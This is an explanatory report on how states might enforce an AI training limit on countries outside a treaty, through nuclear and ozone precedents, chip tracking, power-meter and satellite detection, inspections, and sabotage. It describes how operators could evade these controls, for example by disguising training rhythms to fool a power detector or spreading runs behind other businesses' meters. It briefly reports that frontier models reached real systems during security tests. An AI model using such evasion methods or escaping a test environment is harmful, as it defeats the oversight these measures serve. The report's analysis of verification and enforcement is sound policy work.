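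In 1974 India, which had refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1992 its members have generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to any country that the treaty doesn't recognize as a nuclear-weapon state, unless that country opens all its nuclear sites to inspectors.

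Most countries joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because they didn't need nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and Argentina and Brazil joined in the 1990s after their own rivalry had eased. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for compensation and promises to respect its borders, but Russia later broke its promise. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security to countries that join an AI treaty, but those countries would weigh the offer against what happened to Ukraine.

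India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left in 2003. India objected to a permanent division between nuclear powers and everyone else, and all four thought their security depended on having nuclear weapons. Limits on nuclear exports slowed them down but didn't stop them. Pakistan, for example, used centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands, and bought parts from European companies.

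North Korea is also a test of whether Washington and Beijing can jointly coerce a small country. Both voted for UN sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006 and for much tougher ones in 2017, which banned its coal exports and limited its oil imports. The country kept its weapons and built more. China, which accounts for most of North Korea's trade, did not want its neighbour to collapse and enforced the sanctions unevenly.

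As with nuclear technology, a few suppliers control a key input to AI, which helps enforcement. But the computation needed for a given AI model might fall to a third every year, while the plutonium needed for a bomb does not. The draft's research ban would not bind countries outside the treaty, so if Brazil stayed out, its scientists could keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips. The non-proliferation system has survived four nuclear-armed outsiders, but the draft has to succeed every time, because a single superintelligence is, in the view of Scher and colleagues, as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

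### The trade ban that brought in every country

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did much better. It phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Member countries stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990, and later stopped exporting CFCs to them and buying some of their products that contained CFCs. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

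South Korea at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, but it joined in 1992 because it could not risk losing the member countries that bought its cars and electrical goods. China and India held out, arguing that rich countries had caused the ozone damage and should help pay for substitute chemicals. In 1990 members created a fund for developing countries, with $240 million for the first three years if both joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The treaty also gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits.

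An AI treaty could copy both the trade ban and the fund. The draft largely copies the ban, but its articles on training, chips and research include nothing comparable to the fund. The main reward these articles offer for joining is permission to own and make AI chips under supervision, which is worth little to a country that lacks both the money to buy them and the electricity to run them.

Other features of the ozone case would be harder to reproduce. Substitutes for CFCs were being developed, and a country that stayed outside gained only cheap refrigerants, whereas one that trained powerful AI while everyone else held back might gain an enormous economic or military advantage. A few cheats also did little extra damage to the ozone layer, so members had years to find them and persuade them to stop.

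Trade in AI is also harder to ban at the border. In 1993 the members of the Montreal Protocol decided that they could not feasibly restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing them. Most products of an unlicensed AI model would pose the same problem, because a customs officer cannot tell which model designed a medicine or wrote a program.

The protocol also allowed a country that had not joined to trade like a member if it met the limits and reported its data. Taiwan has had similar arrangements because China's claim to the island keeps it out of most treaties. For example, it accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues propose something similar for AI, and their plan could hardly work without it because TSMC has factories in Taiwan.

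### Stopping cargo at sea

In December 2002 Spanish marines boarded the *So San*, a ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles under a cargo of cement. Yemen had bought the missiles legally, so the United States concluded that it had no right to keep them and let the ship go. The following year President George W. Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose members agree to help one another stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related equipment. More than 100 governments now support it.

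The initiative creates no new right to board ships, so on the high seas a foreign navy still normally needs permission from the country where the ship is registered. The United States therefore made agreements with Panama, Liberia and other countries with large shipping registers. Some of these agreements allow a boarding if the country does not reply to a request within two hours. These countries had good reason to agree because their customers need access to American ports. China has stayed out of the initiative and has questioned whether such interceptions are legal.

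The best-known success came in October 2003, when a German shipowner agreed to divert the *BBC China* to Italy. Inspectors found Malaysian-made centrifuge parts bound for Libya's nuclear programme. Two months later, Libya announced that it would give up the programme, although it had already been negotiating with Britain and the United States.

Searching ships would be a poor way to intercept AI chips, because the chips can be sent by air. A single cargo plane could carry 300 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, in about 38 servers weighing five tonnes in total. Officials could inspect the plane if it landed in a member country, but not if it flew directly between two non-parties. Interception would work better against chip-making equipment. One of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines weighs more than 150 tonnes, and the company's engineers have to install and maintain it.

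### The objection that outsiders never agreed

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not consented to it. If Brazil stayed outside an AI treaty, members could still choose not to sell it chips, but forcing it to abandon a training run would impose the treaty's main duty on it without its consent.

A second complaint is that the two founders would preserve their own lead. They would keep their existing models, including those that took far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, while a latecomer could not lawfully train a model to match them. The council could cap the world's production of AI chips at little more than replacement level, which would tend to preserve each country's present share. Any sale of chip-making equipment, even between members, would need the council's consensus, so either founder could veto a chip factory in India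 even if India had joined and obeyed every rule. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, who soon became India's foreign minister, called the nuclear system "nuclear apartheid", and critics could easily make the same charge against an AI treaty.

The draft is fairer than the nuclear treaty in one respect, because the United States and China would have to obey the same training limit as everyone else. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Other countries could also keep using models whose weights were already public, which would reduce the advantage of owning private ones.

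Members would also benefit from being allowed to own chips, run existing AI services and train specialised models with approval. The nuclear treaty similarly offered members access to civilian reactor technology, which helped persuade many governments to sign when they had little to give up. But India wanted both reactors and a bomb, and it went without most foreign nuclear supplies for decades rather than accept the terms. In 2008, at American urging, the supplier countries exempted India from their export restrictions. A large country that refused to join an AI treaty might expect to win a similar exemption if it waited long enough.

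The most important reply is that harm crosses borders. If a training run in Brazil could kill people in Kenya, Brazil is imposing a risk on Kenyans who never agreed to it either. International law has long recognised this kind of claim. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for smelter fumes that had damaged farms and forests in Washington State. However, the tribunal required serious harm and "clear and convincing evidence" of it, and the fumes had already killed crops.

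Nobody can offer direct evidence of the danger from superintelligence before it exists. Scher and colleagues rely on expert opinion, including a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. A government that accepts that estimate has a strong reason to interfere with its neighbours, while one that sides with the other 62 per cent will see the treaty as two rich countries protecting their position. Much of the dispute about fairness is therefore about how dangerous the technology is, and stronger evidence of danger would do more to win over outside countries than improving the treaty's wording.

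The United Nations Security Council could partly solve the problem of consent, because every UN member has already agreed to carry out its binding decisions. In 2004 the Council used this power to pass Resolution 1540, which requires all countries to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. It could make a training limit binding in the same way if nine of its 15 members voted for it and none of the five permanent members vetoed it. The limit would then have a legal basis that an agreement between two powers lacks, though Brazil and India could still object that they have no veto.

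### How far the diplomacy has got

The United States and China, which would have to lead this coalition, have started to talk about AI risk. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that officials held a first dialogue on AI shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September.

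Trump played down the subject as the summit began, saying "I want to leave it exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The two governments still announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel to contact each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both, though the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

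In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

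These steps resemble the start of the path that Scher and colleagues recommend, which begins with transparency and confidence-building and reaches a full ban much later. But Bessent also said that American companies must keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The United States would have to give up that lead if it accepted the draft treaty. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

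On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Including all countries in the negotiations from the start would partly meet the objection about consent, because Brazil and India would help write the rules. But it would also give many more governments a chance to delay or weaken the rules, and a country could still refuse to ratify the result.

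Enforcement against countries outside the treaty is a long way off. The United States and China have not accepted a limit on their own training runs, so they have no common rule to impose on other countries.

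## Could a large training run be hidden?

Whether a training run can be hidden depends largely on how many chips it needs at once. An H100 working at 40 per cent of its peak performs about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 29,000 of them. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts. Spreading the run over two years would cut the chips and power needed to about a seventh.

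| Training run | Chips for 100 days | Power | Chips for two years | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW | 40 | 0.06 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | 400 | 0.6 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 41 MW | 4,000 | 6 MW |

These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic, and training at 8 bits would roughly halve them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves 16 H100s unregistered. Those chips would take about five years at 16 bits to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, while Scher and colleagues calculate about two years at 8 bits.

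Better training methods also make a fixed compute limit less effective. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, matching the result of a 10²⁴ FLOP run would take only 3.7 × 10²² FLOP three years later, which eleven H100s could do in 100 days.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, still uses it for the current pace of progress, but assumes that efficiency would improve by 50 per cent a year under a treaty that restricts AI research. At that rate, the same work would need about 87 chips after three years, and it would take about eight years for the number to fall to 11.

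### Chip records, satellites and electricity meters

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Officials could track new chips from the factory, but chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that public research has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If each performed like an H100, a million chips could carry out more than 30 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. Investigators would also need to find out where the chips with known owners are.

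The forecasting group AI Futures Project is more hopeful. It estimates that the United States and China could together track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The remaining 1.5 per cent would still be about 300,000 chips.

Satellite images reveal data centres mainly through their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and usually needs a row of cooling towers, which look out of place beside a fairly small building. At 1,000 H100s, the equipment resembles what hospitals and hotels have on their roofs. A hundred H100s fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. In the one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Infrared images can show waste heat, but factories give off heat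 too. Satellite images would probably reveal a 10²⁶ run that lasted 100 days in one building, but might miss the same run if the operator spread it over two years.

Electricity meters can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s with ordinary cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. They draw it day and night, whereas most businesses use far less power after closing. Parshall examined meter readings from 796 large buildings and found only six with similarly steady demand.

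Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. Cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing electricity at about 4,000 sites, by Parshall's estimate, and each site used roughly 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility BC Hydro compared the power entering each part of its network with what customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

A careful operator would put the chips behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the chips, and estimates that about 235,000 American sites could conceal 16 H100s. Inspectors would have to choose among them at random. If they visit a share *s* of the possible hosts, and the operator uses *k* of them, the chance of missing every one is about:

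(1 − *s*)ᵏ

Over two years, a 10²⁶ run would need about 130 such hosts. Parshall calculates that about 2,650 inspections a year would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. A 10²⁵ run would need 13 hosts, which raises the number of inspections to about 24,000 a year. OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, carries out about 30,000 a year. For a 10²⁴ run, which would need two hosts, the same formula gives about 91,000 inspections a year, so random inspection is least useful against runs near the draft treaty's limit.

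Even these numbers depend on inspectors recognising every site they visit and on nobody running the chips on a private generator. If the operator chose only very large hosts, where the extra demand would be harder to notice, Parshall's figure for a 10²⁶ run would rise to about 6,700 inspections a year.

### Messages, informants and inspectors

A training run spread across many sites is hard to detect from its internet traffic. Rahman finds that small sites could train a model together while each used less than 40 megabits per second, which is within the range of an ordinary household connection. The operator can also encrypt the traffic, vary its timing and route it through other servers.

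Spies and intercepted communications can reveal projects that satellites miss, and a state can use both without the target's consent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that other countries would find it hard to check the findings (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Even so, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work.

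Employees and defectors may also reveal a hidden run. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. Those lists probably leave out many technicians and builders. A secret project would involve fewer people, and AI systems that do research could reduce the number further. Parshall thinks one or two full-time technicians could keep 130 small sites running, although electricians and the hosts' own staff might notice the equipment.

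Inspectors can confirm or rule out a suspicion by counting chips and examining what they compute, but someone usually has to tell them where to look. Rahman cites as a precedent the short-notice inspections of nuclear sites that Russia and the United States allowed each other, up to 18 a year. Neither government has ever let foreign inspectors make thousands of visits a year to randomly chosen factories and offices.

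### Training spread over many sites

Chips in an ordinary training run exchange results after every step, so developers put them in one building with very fast links. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the sites combine their changes. Rahman simulated such runs lasting up to about two years, with each site no more powerful than 16 H100s and connections of 100 megabits per second.

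| Training run | Sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

The largest of these runs would waste much of its computation, because a small site can hold only a fairly small model, and extra training improves a small model less and less. Rahman estimates that the 10²⁶ FLOP run would produce a model no better than one an efficient data centre could train with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This estimate is uncertain, because the largest published run of this kind used only 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

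Parshall modified Rahman's simulator, assumed connections ten times faster, and estimated that a 10²⁶ FLOP run would need far fewer sites, between about 130 and 300. Enforcers should plan for the lower estimate, since a fast connection costs little compared with 16 H100s.

Rahman proposes that owners should have to register any group of chips with more memory than 16 H100s, even if its computing power is below the limit. Otherwise, an operator could buy older chips that have a lot of memory for their speed and fit a larger model on each site. Under the proposed rule, the operator would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a less optimistic view of physical monitoring in general, and warns that large training runs could stop being visible within a decade if methods for training across many sites keep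 improving.

### Training disguised as serving users

A developer could also train a model in a known data centre while claiming that the chips were only answering users' questions. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether an electricity meter could detect the training. During training, the chips alternate about once a second between heavy computation and a lull in which they exchange results, so their power use rises and falls regularly. Power use is much less regular when the chips are serving many users.

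In simulations, the detector caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. An operator could blur the rhythm in these readings by varying the amount of work in each training step. The most effective disguise evaded the detector in up to 73 per cent of five-minute readings, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small experiments, that disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more computation to train an equally good model.

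These results are encouraging, but Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tried the detector on a real data centre. It also needs a meter that the operator cannot tamper with, and a government outside the agreement could refuse to let anyone install one.

### A state that hides its own project

Most of these methods work better against a private developer than against a government. A state can falsify its electricity records, turn inspectors away and imprison informants. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private developers but of little use against states.

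A government also has better places to hide chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers a seabed site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. Such a site would be technically possible, but the chips would be hard to repair. A mine would be much easier to work in, and a building that looked like an ordinary factory would be easier still. Parshall counts about 50 industrial sites in the United States, such as refineries and steel mills, that use enough power to conceal 20,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger ones would be hard to hide.

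Even good odds of detection may not put a determined government off. Parshall notes that a rational operator will go ahead if it thinks its chance of being caught is below:

gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If a government thought a secret model was worth 19 times the penalty, it would take the risk whenever the chance of detection was below 95 per cent.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more hopeful, and suggests that with serious effort, governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years. Its proposed scheme could reassure countries that had agreed to be checked, but it involves installing special hardware in the data centres, so it would do little to find a secret project in a country that had refused.

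### False alarms

Suppose an agency uses Kimpson and colleagues' detector on 1,000 data centres, one of which is disguising a training run. On a given day, the detector has an 87 per cent chance of catching that run. If each of the other data centres has a 0.1 per cent chance of setting off an alarm, the agency should also expect about one false alarm a day, so an alarm is slightly more likely to be false than true. Testing the same data centre again the next day would help if the error was random. If a lawful program with a similar rhythm caused the alarm, it would set it off again.

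Baker and colleagues suggest that an agency with unclear evidence should first ask for an explanation. It could then investigate the suspected site more closely, ask for wider access and, in an emergency, demand that the chips be switched off until it finishes investigating. Each of these steps needs the suspect's cooperation. If a non-party refuses, the accusers have to decide whether to impose sanctions or attack based on the evidence they already have.

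The same kind of arithmetic that might lead a government to cheat could lead its rivals to attack too soon. A government that wants to minimise expected harm would attack once the probability of a real violation exceeded:

harm of a mistaken attack ÷ (harm of a mistaken attack + harm of a missed run)

A government will demand less evidence before attacking a suspected training run if it is more afraid of superintelligence. If it thought a missed run would be nine times as harmful as a mistaken attack, it would act on a suspicion of just over 10 per cent, and nearly nine in ten attacks at that level of suspicion would hit an innocent target.

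Western intelligence agencies badly underestimated Iraq's secret nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and inspectors found much of it only afterwards. Before the 2003 invasion, the agencies made the opposite error, concluding that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. American analysts judged that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium, though experts at the US Energy Department correctly thought they were for rockets. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories, which the US secretary of state repeated to the UN Security Council. The United States and its allies invaded even though UN nuclear inspectors had recently reported finding no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

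AI chips are as easy to misread as Iraq's aluminum tubes, since the same hardware can train a banned model or run a shopping website. Iraq had also obstructed inspectors for years, which made its denials hard to believe. Baker and colleagues note that an agency could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That assumption is risky for a non-party, which never promised to cooperate and may have ordinary military or commercial secrets to protect. A non-party might also find it harder than Iraq did to prove its innocence. Investigators searched Iraq after the invasion and found no stockpiles, but a trained model fits on a hard drive, so even a thorough search might not prove that none existed.

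### Can rivals see enough for deterrence to work?

Deterrence by threat of sabotage, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), depends on each side knowing roughly how close the other is to AI dominance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments will often misjudge this. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm could bring a sudden advance without any visible construction. They would also have to watch many laboratories at once. The side being spied on may be unable to tell whether a spy is monitoring its progress or stealing its methods. A government that cannot tell how close its rival is may attack early, partly because it fears that the rival will do the same.

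The essay's main example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American officials in January 2025. This example is weaker evidence than it seems, because DeepSeek had published a detailed report on V3, the model underlying R1, a month earlier. The officials had overlooked public information, which a secret project would not release.

The objection that training runs are hard to observe is also weaker for the largest projects. A bid for dominance that needed hundreds of thousands of chips in a few places would be hard to hide, while a country enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to look for sites with a few dozen chips. But large data centres also serve ordinary users, so seeing one does not show how close its owner is to superintelligence.

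Detection must also come early enough for a government to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the term "response window" for the time a country has to act on a rival's secret advance, and argues that this window shrinks when the two countries are close in ability. If intelligence agencies need six months to find and confirm a site, a two-year run would still be under way when they finish, but a 100-day run would be over before their government could decide what to do.

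## What could sabotage do to a training run?

Sabotage could delay a training run, corrupt the model, destroy hardware, or leave developers unable to trust their own systems. A government enforcing a training limit would want to end the project, but most interference only delays it.

Sabotage can delay a training run without damaging anything, for example by cutting the power. It can corrupt the model, so that training continues but the finished model is weaker or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. It can also destroy chips, or the power and cooling equipment they need. Any of these can make developers lose trust in their systems. Even when nothing is damaged, developers who suspect tampering may stop to check machines that are working properly.

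### Why developers can usually start again

Large training runs often break down, so developers regularly save a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024 was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day. The chips still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training, because the run resumed from the last checkpoint after each fault.

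The copies are also easy to store. Resuming a run takes the model's weights and some running statistics, roughly 14 bytes per weight in all. For a model with a trillion weights that comes to 14 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. A developer can therefore keep copies in other buildings and disconnect some of them from any network. When a good copy survives and the chips still work, the loss is:

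days lost = days of work since the last good copy + days needed to repair the damage

Suppose a developer saves a copy every hour during a 100-day run, and the trouble comes on day 60.

| What happens | Time lost |
|---|---|
| The power fails for three days | 3 days |
| Engineers find that corruption began on day 40 and take three days to fix the cause | 23 days |
| An attack destroys 11 per cent of the chips, with no replacements | 5 days |
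| An attack destroys half the chips, with no replacements | 40 days |
| An attack destroys all the chips, and replacements take six months | 6 months |
| An attack destroys every saved copy but no chips | 60 days |
| Managers stop the run for two weeks to look for tampering that never happened | 14 days |

In every case the developer keeps its staff and what they have learned.

Corrupting a training run does the most damage when nobody notices. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably see the damage before the run ended. They might miss a narrow flaw. Work by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested in October 2025 that corrupting a model through its training data may be easier than researchers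 had believed. But an enforcer worried about safety has little reason to want a hidden flaw, because it could leave the target with a powerful model that behaves unpredictably.

A delay can still be useful if it gives inspectors time to confirm a suspicion or governments time to negotiate. Its value falls as training methods improve. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer that loses six months can restart with about 42 per cent less computation. The enforcer could attack repeatedly, but if monthly attacks each set the run back five days, a 100-day run would still finish in 120 days. MIRI describes tabletop exercises in which players acting for the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. The attacks slowed both sides but stopped neither, though MIRI notes that the sample is small.

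### What Stuxnet did to Iran

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted building it. Around the end of 2009, Iran removed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz, and analysts blame Stuxnet for most of those losses.

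Iran replaced the machines within months, and Natanz produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009. David Sanger reported in the New York Times in 2012 that Obama administration officials estimated the operation had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Other experts doubted that estimate. Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the attacks and that the worm might even have helped Iran on balance, partly by making it more careful about security.

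Some of the delay came from loss of trust. Stuxnet showed operators normal readings while it damaged the machines, so they first blamed faulty parts or one another. According to Sanger, managers shut down whole groups of 164 centrifuges to look for sabotage and dismissed some staff. Because they no longer trusted their instruments, they eventually stationed people inside the plant to report by radio what they saw.

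Stuxnet also spread far beyond Natanz. By September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40 per cent of them outside Iran. Few of those infections did physical harm, because the worm's designers had made it act only on equipment arranged like that at Natanz. An attack on a training run would be harder to limit in this way, since a banned project may use the same chips and software as thousands of lawful data centres, including the attacker's own.

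### Did bombing Osirak slow Iraq down?

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Iraq never rebuilt it. Defenders of the strike say it removed Iraq's most immediate source of plutonium, and that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began almost ten years later.

The political scientists Dan Reiter and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer are more sceptical. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors would have watched it. Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq's weapons effort lacked direction and firm political support before the strike. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein backed a secret programme to enrich uranium instead. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said the staff grew from 400 to 7,000.

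The strike probably closed one of Iraq's routes to a bomb but sped up its nuclear programme as a whole, and it moved the work to places that foreign intelligence agencies largely missed. A government that lost a visible data centre might likewise spend more on AI and hide it better. But Iraq could switch from plutonium to uranium, while a government under a chip embargo has no substitute for chips. It would have to smuggle them, make its own or use those it had left.

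### The data centre attacks of 2026

Iran and Ukraine both attacked large data centres in 2026, though neither was trying to enforce an AI rule. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they struck Amazon because it supported the American military (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, according to CFR's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

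In early March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) describes structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. People in the UAE could not check their bank balances, pay for taxis or order food, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes*.

AWS divides each region into at least three zones, all within 100 kilometres of one another, so that the others can take over if one fails. The strikes damaged several sites at once, so this arrangement failed (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). Drone attacks disrupted the Bahrain service again later in March.

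Six months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones or only in Bahrain. The damage in Bahrain exceeded what AWS's services were designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Most customers had already restarted in other regions from backups or from data they could still copy. AWS was still replacing the damaged equipment.

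Between 8 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones struck three of the six main data centres of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Russians lost access to taxis, payments, deliveries and email, and many banks, shops and news sites that used Yandex's servers also went offline. Yandex had regularly practised moving work to its other data centres when one shut down, but Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* reports that two of the three sites were closed entirely. Replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

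By 10 November, Yandex had restored access to 97.16 per cent of its cloud customers' data. It could not recover the other 2.84 per cent, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Customers who had turned on automatic backups lost nothing, as The Moscow Times reported in *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026).

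An enforcer could easily believe it had destroyed chips that had in fact survived. After the Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers, specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) thought fire and smoke had probably damaged all three of the company's supercomputers, and that replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years. Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) reports that on 26 October Yandex said all three were unharmed, and that it had moved them to new sites and would use them to train language models again. Yandex does, however, have an interest in reassuring its customers.

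Like the customers who had backups, a developer with a saved copy in another city would still have its model. It would have more trouble finding somewhere to continue the run. Amazon could offer its customers space in dozens of other regions, but few operators have the 29,000 idle H100s that a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs.

### AI in attack and defence

AI is making cyberattacks faster and cheaper. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. AISI had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing power, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). In April, AISI's strongest reported result was a model beating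 a small, weakly defended network.

A real attack would be harder. The simulated network had no security team trying to stop the intruder, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI had also turned off the safeguards that limit the public versions, though a state with its own models could do the same. Better AI may help an attacker break into a company's network, but that is only part of sabotaging a training run, and the attacker still couldn't erase a copy kept on a disconnected drive.

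Smaller states may soon have similar tools. In 2026 AISI found that two leading open models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the larger jumps closed models have since made.

Defenders use AI too. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said AI was helping companies find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The developers of Linux, which runs most AI servers, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. AISI has used frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform.

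For now, AI seems to help attackers more than defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) cites the NCSC's Dave Chismon, who argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. In late November, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. But *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses. Careless organisations are therefore in the most danger, and a government guarding a secret training run is unlikely to be careless.

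Automated attacks could also spread to the wrong targets, as Stuxnet did. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. A state that used AI agents for sabotage would need much better control over them.

### Which projects are easiest to sabotage?

A third country would usually be easier to sabotage than the United States or China because it has fewer places to move a training run. China could replace a destroyed cluster of 29,000 H100s with about 1.5 per cent of the computing power it had at the end of 2025. A country with only one cluster of that size would have to buy new chips abroad. If its suppliers were also enforcing the limit, they would refuse to sell, and damage that would delay China by a few weeks could delay that country by years.

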